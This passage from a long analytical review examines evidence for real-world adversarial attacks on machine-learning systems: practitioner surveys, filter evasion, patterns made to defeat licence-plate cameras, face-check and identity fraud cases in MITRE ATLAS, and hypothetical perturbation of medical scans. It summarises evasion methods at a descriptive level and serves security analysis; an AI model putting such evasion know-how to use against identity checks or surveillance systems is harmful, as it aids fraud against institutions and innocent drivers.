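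The conclusion of "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is more tentative than its title. The researchers write that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!"

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said they had encountered somebody circumventing an AI system. When asked for details, only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Others described data breaches or ordinary hacking, and some gave no usable answer.

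Three of the five described evasion. One had seen job seekers spamming a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two mentioned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. None of the three clearly described anyone altering an image to deceive a model.

One participant had seen users try out comments to learn what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share the results to help others get past them. In this manual form of query attack, many people can each make a few attempts and pool what they learn, collecting a lot of information without any one account behaving suspiciously.

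These answers are a weak guide to how often attacks happen. Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice and recognise, and fewer than three in ten participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier study based on 15 interviews, also found that participants were familiar with few of the attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that people with a background in security worried more about such attacks, but they surveyed only 12 professionals, and the level of worry doesn't show whether attacks occurred.

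A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do with their AI systems. In 4.1 per cent of cases, outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Without the requirement of model access, as in a black-box attack, the share rose to 34.6 per cent.

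About 37 per cent of participants let outsiders make no queries, 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100 and another 16 per cent set no limit. Most black-box attacks in the review that the researchers used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 5 per cent of participants allowed a number in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would still work on systems with no limit.

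The survey covered AI systems of every kind, from healthcare to cars, and many participants skipped some questions, so its percentages can't be applied to content filters or plate readers. But they do suggest that the white-box access common in laboratory experiments is rare in practice.

### Whether cheap tricks are the whole story

The main reason to think that real evaders use cheap tricks is that, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, an attacker will choose the least expensive method that works. In the Chinese study, random noise worked and the customers tolerated it. An evader who posts in bulk also doesn't need a high success rate. At 3.12 per cent, the median that Alecci and colleagues found for colour changes on current services, about 39 of 1,238 variants of a picture would get through.

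Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter argument from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing the perturbation was not the part of an attack that took the most effort. The attacker also has to build a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Earlier, Battista Biggio, whose early work on evasion appears above, had argued that an automated search over realistic changes could still find blind spots in complex systems. They were discussing malware, but the disagreement applies to images too. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks and Biggio about subtle ones.

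One reply to the cost argument is that investigators wouldn't notice a good optimised attack. This is a fair criticism of the phishing study, which started from cases the detector had scored as uncertain. It is less convincing for banned pictures on public platforms, because any user who sees an explicit picture can report it, even if the perturbation is invisible. A moderator who sees no alteration should then wonder why the filter passed it. The reply is stronger for private groups, where nobody may want to report the picture, and for errors that leave nothing for the public to see, such as an unread number plate.

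The other reply is that the tools have become easier to use. Yuan and colleagues collected their images in 2018, and the phishing pages date from 2022. Since then, Zhang and colleagues have shown that old methods and public models are enough to fool current commercial filters, so an attacker may no longer need to build a surrogate. *PhishGen* (2026), which compares AI-generated phishing pages with 64 kits that criminals had used, states that language models let people with minimal technical skill produce phishing pages. Language models could also help people who know nothing about gradients produce a perturbation program.

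But tools that are easier to use also make simple tricks easier. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) tests automated evasion that imitates human methods by repeatedly revising the content. It counts an attempt as successful only if the harmful intent remains readable. For each of the ten most vulnerable types of content, it reports success rates above 85 per cent. These are the worst cases in a laboratory benchmark, but they suggest that an evader with better software could automate trial and error instead of using gradient-based attacks.

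Recent observations of real users also suggest that people use simple methods, though they are inconclusive for images. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined chat histories from a gaming platform and found users getting round the filter with altered spellings, abbreviations and substitute words. The study chose users whose messages the filter had often masked, so it would have missed anyone who evaded it consistently. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) states that a meaningful share of phishing kits now display their login forms as images to defeat software that reads text, but gives no figure. Because the software doesn't read images, this method requires no perturbation.

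This evidence suggests that advertisers in 2018 and phishers in 2022 usually used simple tricks. It gives much weaker support to the claim that nobody computes perturbations, and the field evidence on images is too old to show whether the methods of 2026 have changed what evaders do.

### Evidence that would decide it

A better study would start with violations that a filter had passed with high confidence and that people found later through user reports or random checks. The platform would have to keep the files exactly as users uploaded them, because compression can destroy a faint perturbation. Few outsiders could do this without the platform's help.

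Investigators could then test the alteration if they also had an unaltered copy of the picture. Subtracting the original from the altered picture leaves the perturbation, which they could turn upside down and add back to the original. Random noise should still work about as well as before, but a computed perturbation should lose much of its effect. Elsayed and colleagues used the same kind of control in experiments with human viewers. The test wouldn't work for blur or covering, and investigators would need access to the filter, or at least to a model that the altered picture also fooled.

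Evaders' own software would be more direct evidence. *PhishGen* shows that researchers can obtain working criminal kits, and a similar collection of image-altering programs might contain code that computes gradients. Finding one such program in use would disprove the claim that real attackers never compute gradients, but it would reveal little about how many do.

To estimate that share, researchers would have to count campaigns instead of images. Suppose the 19 campaigns Yuan and colleagues found were independent and the search would have detected any computed perturbation. Finding none would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with almost 15 per cent of all such campaigns using them. Lowering that upper limit to below 5 per cent would take about 59 campaigns without any.

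## Case reports: patterns made to defeat licence-plate cameras

The advertisers and phishers in the field studies apparently did not need computed patterns, but two Americans have made them openly to show that the cameras police use to track cars can fail. In 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, demonstrated a sticker for licence plates. In 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, helped cover a whole car in a printed pattern. Headlines about both cases said that the patterns fool police cameras, but the published measurements support only a much weaker claim.

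### Four stages and their failures

A plate reader detects a vehicle, finds the plate in the picture, reads the characters and compares the number with a list. Truthout's *A Vast Camera System Now Feeds Information to Police* describes police "hotlists" of wanted cars; a toll operator would instead look up the owner's account. The consequences of a failure depend on the stage at which it occurs.

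| Stage | If the software misses something | If the software makes a false identification |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the vehicle | The camera may save no picture, leaving nothing to fine, bill or search | The camera saves a useless picture |
| Find the plate | The picture has no number attached, but a clerk may still be able to read it | The software treats other text as a plate |
| Read the characters | A search for the number won't find the car | Another driver may get the fine, the bill or the police alert |
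| Match the list | A wanted car passes without an alert, though its number stays in the records | Police may stop an innocent driver |

A driver who defeats only the plate-finding stage might avoid an automatic toll but still appear in a police search. Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) reports that the cameras also record a car's make, model and bumper stickers, which together often identify it.

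Some people have tried to cause false identifications instead. The designer Kate Rose made clothes printed with imitation plates to confuse licence-plate readers, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*.

Plate readers also make serious mistakes without an attacker. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Schneier quotes a writer whom police arrested in a Range Rover after the system wrongly matched its plate to a stolen one. Someone had entered the stolen plate without its two small digits, and the software also ignored the small digits on the Range Rover's plate, so the remaining characters matched.

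Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department that found misread plates in 71 per cent of alerts from Flock Safety, a company that leases cameras to police and private customers. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* states that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time. This appears to be the same finding, with the error rate for alerts misreported as the rate for all plates.

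The two rates can differ widely because, as with hash matching, a few errors among many readings can outnumber the genuine matches. If, among a million cars, cameras correctly read the plates of ten wanted ones but misread the plates of 25 others as numbers on the list, 25 of the 35 alerts, or 71 per cent, are wrong.

### Jordan's plate sticker

Jordan presented his patterns in a video about Flock. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* reports that he aimed them at systems like YOLOv8, a general object detector, and OpenALPR, a plate-reading program. People could still read the plate, but the software misread it or didn't find it. The failure therefore came at the second or third stage, after the camera had taken a usable picture.

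Neither program is known to run in Flock's cameras. In a Coconote transcript of the video, Jordan says the system finds the plate with an image segmentation model "or something similar", which suggests that he was working from a general idea of its design. His results would apply to Flock only if the patterns transferred to its software, and the 2024 tests on production cars showed that physical attacks can transfer badly to commercial systems.

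Carscoops' headline, *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, claims more than the article supports. The article says the software "often" misclassifies the plate and doesn't record it, but gives no success rate, number of trials or viewing distance. It also doesn't identify any police camera on which Jordan tried the sticker. His demonstration is reasonable evidence that a legible plate can defeat some plate-reading software, but it doesn't establish that the sticker works on police cameras.

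### Swearingen's patterned car

Working with Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns, and they drove it past a live Flock camera. He announced the result in August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he told a reporter, as quoted by TechSpot. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops repeated the claim in its headline, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026).

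A few weeks later, Donut Media's video showed a more mixed result, which Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes.

| Condition of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No pattern | The camera detected a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence |
| Pattern on the body | The camera still detected it, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| Pattern on the body and over the windows | The camera didn't trigger |

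Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a car with at least 75 per cent confidence. If that is right, the covered car defeated the first stage, and the later stages had nothing to process. The test therefore doesn't show whether the software could have read the plate, and Carscoops doesn't report whether the plate stayed visible to people.

Carscoops also does not report the number of passes. Even three successes in three passes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, since at that rate all three passes would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The team could also see the camera's confidence score, which a driver passing a police camera cannot.

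A larger problem is that the only success came after the team covered the windows, which changes a car's appearance whatever is printed on the covering. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of the covering, the team would have needed to repeat the drive with the same surfaces covered in plain material. Carscoops mentions no such comparison. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary, Swearingen's clothing research did compare each garment's score with that of a solid black one of the same size.

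The 31 million attempts that Bitdefender reports were rounds of an automated search for a pattern, not drives past a camera. Bitdefender also reports success against 11 detection algorithms, including the software behind Flock's plate readers. However, the 11 models that hamradio.my lists detect people, detect faces or recognise faces, and none of them reads plates or detects cars. One is a person detector taken from a commercial surveillance camera, which may be the source of the claim about Flock. In simulations, full-coverage clothing hid the wearer from that detector in 148 of 240 cases (61.7 per cent).

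Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the result. His clothing project had raised more than $130,000 through crowdfunding by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. But the video shows the failures as well as the success, which makes it more believable than the August announcement. Carscoops quotes no response from Flock. Jordan appears in the video with his plate stickers, but Carscoops reports no trial of them on the Flock camera and calls them only a potential loophole.

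### A measured test of a patterned border

Jordan had suggested that a pattern might work on a plate holder, without touching the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), of the University of Texas at Austin, tested this idea much more carefully in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, using a printed border that surrounds the plate but covers none of it. They designed the border for one car and one plate, and had white-box access to the one open-source plate reader they targeted.

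The researchers photographed the car from a grid of positions up to 50 feet (about 15 metres) away, in four kinds of light, and also filmed it from a drone. From a distance, the plate reader often couldn't find the plate even without the border, so they switched to a larger version of its detector for the ground-level tests.

Across all the physical tests, the border reduced correct readings by 49.2 per cent. The 60 per cent reduction given in the abstract is for full sunlight. This percentage is relative to the number of correct readings without the border. If the plate reader read 80 pictures in 100 correctly without the border, a 60 per cent reduction would leave 32.

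A second border, meant to make the plate reader output a particular wrong number, worked in 13.8 per cent of cases. That number differed from the real one by only two characters, which made it an easier target than an unrelated plate number.

At night with a camera flash, the border increased correct readings by 35 per cent, although it was designed to prevent them. Plates reflect light back towards its source, so the flash made the plate stand out, and the researchers think the border then helped the software locate it. They had expected the attack to fail under flash, and they didn't test infrared cameras. Supracite's *Flock Safety* (2026), a draft analysis of Flock's patents, describes a method that takes another picture under a different wavelength if the first is hard to read. A patent doesn't prove that Flock uses the method, but daylight tests can't replace tests on a camera with its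 own lighting.

Halving the rate at which cameras read a plate offers limited protection against tracking. Suppose a camera normally reads a plate on 80 per cent of passes and the border reduces this to about 41 per cent. If the readings were independent, a car passing four such cameras would go unread by all of them only about 12 per cent of the time. At a toll with a single camera, the car would go unread about 59 per cent of the time.

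Earlier studies also leave a gap between results in software and results on the road. Of the six that Kalidasu and Ganapathy compare with their own, four altered only digital images. A fifth tested its printed border on a single picture taken in ideal conditions. The sixth, by Zha and others, reported 91.4 per cent success in making a plate reader output a chosen number, but it used an electronic device attached to the car.

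The Texas study cost less than $100, excluding the evaluation, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two main technical ideas. This supports the argument that evaders no longer need to understand gradients to compute a pattern, although the researchers still needed the plate reader's weights. They didn't try commercial systems and don't claim that the border would work on another plate, car or plate reader.

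### Whether anyone has escaped a fine or a search

No published case identifies a driver who used a computed pattern to escape a fine, a toll or a police search. A successful evasion might leave no record, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about how often people try. The known demonstrations wouldn't count as such cases even if they had worked perfectly, because nobody was trying to fine, bill or find the drivers.

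Drivers have a better reason than the Chinese advertisers to want a subtle pattern. A police officer can see a covered plate and stop the car, while a plate that people can read attracts no attention. Jordan's sticker is subtle enough, but anyone could pick out the Yaris in traffic.

Most of the reported resistance uses cruder methods. Anderson describes a man in Minnesota who holds a sign on a long pole in front of a Flock camera, and other people who vandalise cameras. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear* reports online discussions of tinted and reflective plate covers. An opinion piece in The Apopka Chief, a Florida newspaper, cites a 150 per cent rise in covered or obscured plates between 2022 and 2023 as a reason for the state's new law. It doesn't give the underlying counts or suggest that computed patterns contributed.

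### What Florida forbids

Section 320.061 is one of two sections of Florida law that could apply to a pattern that people can read through but machines can't. The text, in the Florida Senate's *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates* (2025), forbids attaching material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the plate's "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability". Interfering with any one of these is enough, so a sticker can break the law by making a plate harder to detect even if the plate stays perfectly legible. The section also forbids interfering with the ability to record the plate. It applies to people who act knowingly, and its plain wording covers a sticker like Jordan's if the sticker works.

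Section 320.262, the Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025), covers a device designed or adapted to be installed on a vehicle for the purpose of interfering with the detection or recording of a plate. A device could therefore be illegal even if it failed on every camera. A court would still have to decide whether a printed sticker, or a wrap covering the rest of the car, is a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device".

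| Conduct | Offence in Florida |
|---|---|
| Knowingly attaching material that interferes with a plate | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid detection or arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

The Miami Herald reports that a second-degree misdemeanour carries up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. Section 320.262 makes no exception for research, so someone who builds a device to test a camera faces a heavier charge than someone who only owns one.

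The reference to machines isn't a response to Jordan. *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (Marsey, 2025) reports that the rule against obscuring plates changed little in substance when the legislature turned it from a traffic infraction into a crime on 1 October 2025. The new penalties caused confusion about ordinary decorative frames. In December the state told police in a memo that frames were legal if they left the number and the validation sticker visible (Florida Police Chiefs Association [FPCA], 2025).

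The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, then added an exception to both sections. A frame or decorative border is not an offence if it doesn't "obscure the visibility" of the number or the validation sticker. This may protect a patterned border that covers nothing, even if it confuses a plate reader. A prosecutor could argue that a border computed to defeat cameras isn't decorative, or that "visibility" includes visibility to a machine. The exception wouldn't help someone who puts a sticker on the plate itself, unless a court treated the sticker as a frame.

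Texas law prohibits coatings, coverings and attached stickers that interfere with a plate's readability, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is none of these. They cite one ruling that a frame isn't an "insignia" under the statute, and others that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the text. Those cases didn't involve patterns aimed at software, so no court has tested the claim that the border is "street-legal".

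Published reports describe no prosecution for a computed pattern in either state. Ground News' *Florida License Plate Frame Law's Confusion Forces State to Clarify the Rules*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, mentions more than a dozen citations in Central Florida in late 2025, but these were issued during the dispute over frames. WUSF's *Memo* (2025) reports that officers often planned to give warnings for a first, unintentional offence.

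### Protection from tracking and the cost to enforcement

The argument for resisting the cameras is based on the scale of the tracking. An older paper by the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, cites Flock's statement that its cameras photograph more than a billion vehicles a month. Police can enter a plate number and retrieve the car's movements over a chosen period. Almost none of the drivers in such a database are suspects, and drivers can't opt out. Critics quoted by Anderson argue that this tracking may violate the Fourth Amendment, the US constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

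Anderson reports that a Texas sheriff's office used the network to look for a woman who may have had an abortion. Schneier quotes an investigation that found at least hundreds of searches for people instead of cars, some of which mentioned race. The right-to-repair campaigner Louis Rossmann objects that Florida's law punishes people for challenging surveillance even when an officer can read the plate and nobody has used the device in a crime.

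The case for the cameras is that they help to solve crimes. Flock claims to have supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025 and helped to find over 10,000 missing people. FOX 5 Atlanta reports the company's estimate that its technology assisted in about 20 per cent of solved cases where police used it. These figures come from the seller, and "assisted" doesn't mean that police would have failed without the cameras. Still, an immediate alert could help police find a stolen car or a missing person, and a pattern that hides a car from improper searches also hides it from legitimate ones.

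The argument for resistance is weaker when drivers use these patterns to avoid tolls and fines. A driver who avoids a toll passes the cost to others, and if the camera reads a wrong number, the bill or the police may go to somebody else. The 13.8 per cent impersonation rate in the Texas study is low, but a single error could lead to an arrest like the one in the Range Rover for the owner of the other plate.

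Much of the privacy complaint concerns how long companies keep records and who can search them, and rules can address both without making plates unreadable. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Flock made misuse detection mandatory for all customers and cut its default retention period from 30 days to one week in some places. Denver had dropped Flock in February and is now contracting with another supplier, Axon, to operate its plate readers under new rules on keeping data and sharing it with federal authorities. Unlike a sticker, shorter retention protects every driver and leaves immediate alerts intact. However, drivers have to trust the police and the company to follow the rules, and some drivers want a pattern because they distrust both.

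## Incident records: face checks, tax fraud and medical claims

Fraud against face checks should leave better records than evasion of road cameras. Money usually goes missing when someone cheats an identity check, so tax offices, banks and prosecutors have good reason to find out how it was done, whereas an unread number plate may leave nothing to investigate. The records do contain large frauds, including one that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has called an adversarial attack, though the method used doesn't support that label.

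### Incidents and exercises in MITRE ATLAS

Since 2020, MITRE has maintained ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems that includes case studies. It is modelled on an older MITRE catalogue of hacking methods. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS draws on both real attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by security teams.

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 68 case studies, of which 50 are labelled as exercises and 18 as incidents. An exercise is a test by researchers or by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Most of the list is therefore not evidence of real attacks.

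The "incident" label is also fairly loose. One of the 18 incidents is about researchers who found that Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had left its source code exposed. They could have misused what they found, but the entry doesn't report that anyone did. Most of the other incidents involve stolen accounts, malware hidden in downloadable models and similar problems, rather than images.

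MITRE also breaks the case studies into steps and files each step under a technique. One technique covers a fraudster in a wig, a prepared video and a printed pattern computed on a surrogate model, because all three evade a model. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, and the catalogue now rates them as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Because the technique is so broad, even a rating of "realized" wouldn't show that anyone had used a perturbation outside a test.

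### The Chinese tax fraud

South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, based on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives the fullest account of the case. Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a scheme that had run since 2018. The group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths.

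The government's tax platform verified users' identities with a live face check. One suspect said the phone's camera didn't start during the check and the system received the prepared video instead. After passing the check as other people, the group could use a shell company to issue false tax invoices to clients. China's tax administration uses these invoices to track payments, so a false one presumably lets a company claim an expense it never had.

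Prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Later accounts described this amount as money the group had taken. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the pair allegedly "netted" 500 million yuan. The ATLAS entry states that they fraudulently collected $77 million, and MITRE's fact sheet refers to "losses of over $77 million". The dollar figures may differ slightly because of the exchange rate.

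The value of the invoices does not show how much the group earned or how much tax the state lost. At a hypothetical fee of 5 per cent, the group would have earned 25 million yuan. The Star (2021), which carried the same newspaper report, puts its gains only at "millions of yuan". The tax lost would depend on how much the clients saved by using the invoices, and nobody has published a figure for it.

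The recipient of the invoices also changed as people retold the story. Raff, Benaroch and Farris write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the attackers invoiced the government, but the prosecutors described invoices that a shell company issued to its clients.

### Whether it was an adversarial attack

The tax platform matched the right face but wrongly accepted that the person was in front of the camera.

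That error is arguably adversarial. The definition requires software to misread an altered input that people would read correctly, and the error meets it if a person watching the video could have seen that it was an animated photograph. The published accounts don't describe how convincing the videos looked.

But the fraud worked because the prepared video replaced the camera's signal, so "injection attack" is the better label. A genuine recording of the victim nodding and blinking could have worked just as well as an altered one, and it would have contained no manipulation for a model to detect.

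MITRE's breakdown of the case supports this. ATLAS has a separate technique for crafting adversarial data, which MITRE assigns to several exercises but not to the tax fraud. The fact sheet's wording is accurate only if "adversarial attack" means any malicious attack on an AI system.

### Tests on a face service and on Microsoft's systems

The catalogue does contain a textbook attack on a commercial face-identification service, but MITRE's own red team carried it out. The team used an ordinary account to query the service and find out which people it could identify. It then trained a surrogate model on public data, computed a patch designed to work under varied viewing conditions, and printed it. The patch made the service identify people as somebody else, as the team had intended.

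This is a harder test than the experiments with printed glasses, most of which assumed white-box access. It combined transfer to a commercial model, a physical object and a targeted error, each of which tends to reduce an attacker's chances. The entry is evidence that such an attack could work on one service in about 2020, but it gives no success rate or number of attempts and doesn't link to a fuller report.

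Microsoft's red team began its test on the Azure cloud platform with an ordinary network intrusion, using a valid account to get in, then finding and copying the model and its training data. The team prepared adversarial inputs offline, checked them against the live service and then used them to achieve its goal of disrupting the service. It is unclear from the entry whether the model processed images. The test shows how an attacker could obtain white-box access to a private model, although an intruder with that much access may have simpler ways to disrupt the service.

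A second Microsoft exercise definitely involved images. It targeted a new product for running AI on local devices instead of in a data centre. The team started from a public version of the model and built an automated system that kept altering a picture, in ways people couldn't notice, until the model misclassified it. The product wasn't enforcing a rule, so the exercise is closer to the digital experiments than to filter evasion.

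In another exercise, much closer to the tax fraud, the red team of iProov, which sells face verification, injected face-swapped images into an identity check on a mobile phone. The images passed both the face match and the tests for a live person. iProov has a commercial interest in publicising such weaknesses, but criminals had already exploited a similar one in the tax fraud.

### Counting the relevant incidents

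Four of the 18 ATLAS entries that MITRE labels as incidents are relevant here. In each, someone altered or fabricated an image or video for an automated check, and the check was of a kind that enforces a rule for a real organisation, such as who may open an account or which websites to block.

| Incident | What the software was meant to accept | Outcome | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform | A video made from a victim's photograph | The platform accepted it | No, the face matched and the video replaced the camera's signal |
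| ID.me, an identity-check company | A selfie in a wig and a forged licence showing the same man in the same wig | California approved dozens of false unemployment claims | No, the two faces really did match |
| Commercial phishing detector | Company logos altered by hand | The logo model missed them, but other parts of the system flagged the pages | Yes, by simple obfuscation |
| Deepfake tool on sale to criminals | Generated identity documents and selfie videos | The entry names no check that a buyer defeated | None described |

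The ID.me case shows that a successful fraud may need little image processing. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false claims using other people's identities and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained forged licences that combined the victims' details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The face matcher correctly matched his selfies to the licence photographs, but the licence check failed to detect the forgeries. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

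The phishing entry is based on the 100 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. MITRE's summary is more definite than their study, where the detector was uncertain enough about the pages to need human analysts. In both accounts, the altered logos fooled one component but did not get the pages safely past the whole system.

The total depends on the counting rule. Leaving out the deepfake tool, because its entry describes no particular use of it, reduces the count from four to three. Counting only cases in which a model misread something that people could read correctly leaves only the phishing case, and counting only cases in which somebody computed a perturbation leaves none.

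The lack of incidents in this catalogue is weak evidence that nobody does it. MITRE relies on contributors to choose which cases to submit, and recent additions have focused on language models and AI agents. MITRE (2024) also opened a website for reporting AI incidents, but like the AI Incident Database, it can include only evasions that somebody noticed.

The catalogue also lacks cases recorded elsewhere. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a criminal network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 face videos, which fraudsters used to get past face recognition and register false accounts. The report appeared in March 2026, but the July edition of ATLAS has no entry for the case. In August, OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) reported that a court had sentenced a student in Changsha for using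 similar videos against payment platforms, helping thieves take more than 50,000 yuan.

Both OECD summaries were generated by software from other reports, so their details need checking against court or police documents. Neither explains how the videos reached the face check, but they suggest that the method used in the tax fraud has spread. Both describe fraudsters generating a victim's face rather than perturbing an image of their own.

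### Six reasons to doubt a "real-world" case

Raff and colleagues looked more closely at what people mean when they call an attack on machine learning "real-world". They required the event to have happened outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. Many well-known cases fail this test. They give six reasons why a reported attack may pose less risk than it seems to:

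1. The attacker could achieve the same goal more easily in another way.
2. The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with existing methods outside machine learning.
4. It took place only in an academic setting, with selected data and without the rest of a working system.
5. Academics simulated real conditions or attacked a real product, but without malice, and it is unclear who would do so in earnest.
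6. Outsiders found the weakness and told the company, which acted on it. Criminals would have a motive to use it, but nobody may have confirmed that they did.

They applied these reasons to eight cases, most of them from ATLAS and the rest from prominent papers. They left out ATLAS entries that had no detailed source elsewhere or in which people had done all the work by hand. The tax fraud was the only case in which criminals had attacked a system for money.

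For the tax fraud, Raff and colleagues give only the third reason, that the defender had better options. The tax office could have required fingerprints, or registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key to sign with. This is a sound criticism of the platform's design, though in-person registration would have removed much of the convenience of an online service. The list combines reasons to doubt that an attack happened with reasons to doubt that a more robust model is the right response, and only the second kind applies to the tax fraud.

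MITRE's test on the face service isn't among the eight cases, but it raises both kinds of doubt. The fifth reason applies most directly, since the testers meant no harm. The first is also plausible, because the ID.me fraudster passed a face check with a wig and a forged licence, without training a surrogate or printing a patch. That method doesn't suit every check, though. A forged licence wouldn't help someone avoid being recognised by a camera at an entrance, for instance.

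Raff and colleagues make a related objection to a printed patch that researchers designed for a hat to defeat face recognition. The patch worked much less well on other recognition models, and, as with patterned cars, a conspicuous sticker may attract unwanted attention, though only if somebody is watching.

The argument that attackers have easier alternatives may also weaken over time. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the models will eventually become the easiest option. They consider governments and banks especially at risk, because governments face hostile states with large resources and banks offer large rewards. Their wider case against paying for robust models depends on a separate cost calculation.

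### Altering scans to win medical claims

The use of adversarial examples in medical claims has been proposed but not documented. If an insurer paid for an operation only when a model detected disease in a scan, a clinic that earns money from each operation would profit if the model misclassified a healthy patient's scan as diseased. A drug company might have a similar motive if a regulator accepted automated readings of scans from its trials.

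Raff and colleagues cite *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and others, *Science*, 2019) for the possibility of altering a scan to change a diagnosis. A perturbation might make a model classify a harmless growth as cancer, or cancer as harmless. Raff and colleagues accept that the idea is horrifying but doubt that anyone would do it this way. An attacker would have to gain access to the scan and alter it unnoticed, even though changing the patient's written record could produce the same result with much less effort.

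This objection is strongest when the attacker is an outsider who has broken into a hospital. A dishonest clinic already holds both the scan and the record, so it doesn't need to break in. Changing the record would still be easier than changing the scan, as long as the insurer trusted the record.

Changing the record is easier than tampering with the scan, but it is no longer enough if the insurer's model reads the scan itself. A claim for cancer treatment would fail if the model found no cancer in the scan, whatever the doctor had written. Automated image checks could therefore give the clinic a reason to tamper with the scan.

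Even then, the clinic could instead submit a scan from another patient who really has the disease, which requires no knowledge of the model. To use a perturbation, the clinic would need one that transferred to the insurer's private model, or enough decisions from the insurer to find one by trial and error. An insurer could look for reused scans by matching them against earlier claims, much as platforms look for copies of banned pictures, but it would miss a scan it had never received.

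A perturbed scan has an advantage over a substituted one because it comes from the patient. If an investigator compared it with the patient's other scans, the anatomy would match. The clinic could then blame the false diagnosis on the insurer's software.

The same property makes the fraud easier to catch, because a doctor who looked at the scan would still see a healthy patient. If the insurer had doctors reread a random 2 per cent of scans, a clinic that submitted 100 perturbed scans would have an 87 per cent chance of having at least one reread (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). One disagreement between doctor and software might look like an ordinary software error, but several from the same clinic would look suspicious. A substituted scan would pass this review because it shows real disease.

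None of the 68 ATLAS case studies involves a medical image, and there is no known case of anyone using a perturbed scan to obtain a payment or an approval. Raff and colleagues observe that health institutions don't yet seem to suffer such attacks. Criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays, because it offers a larger reward for less effort. That explanation fits outside criminals better than it fits a dishonest clinic, whose false claims might never lead to an incident report.

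## Defence trials, the cost of robustness and legal duties

An insurer that has doctors reread a few scans protects its payments without changing its model. Researchers have mostly tried to change the model so that perturbations no longer cause it to misclassify images. One method has held up since 2017, but it makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Dozens of methods that need less computation have failed.

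### Training on perturbed images

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the loss small on images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small on the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

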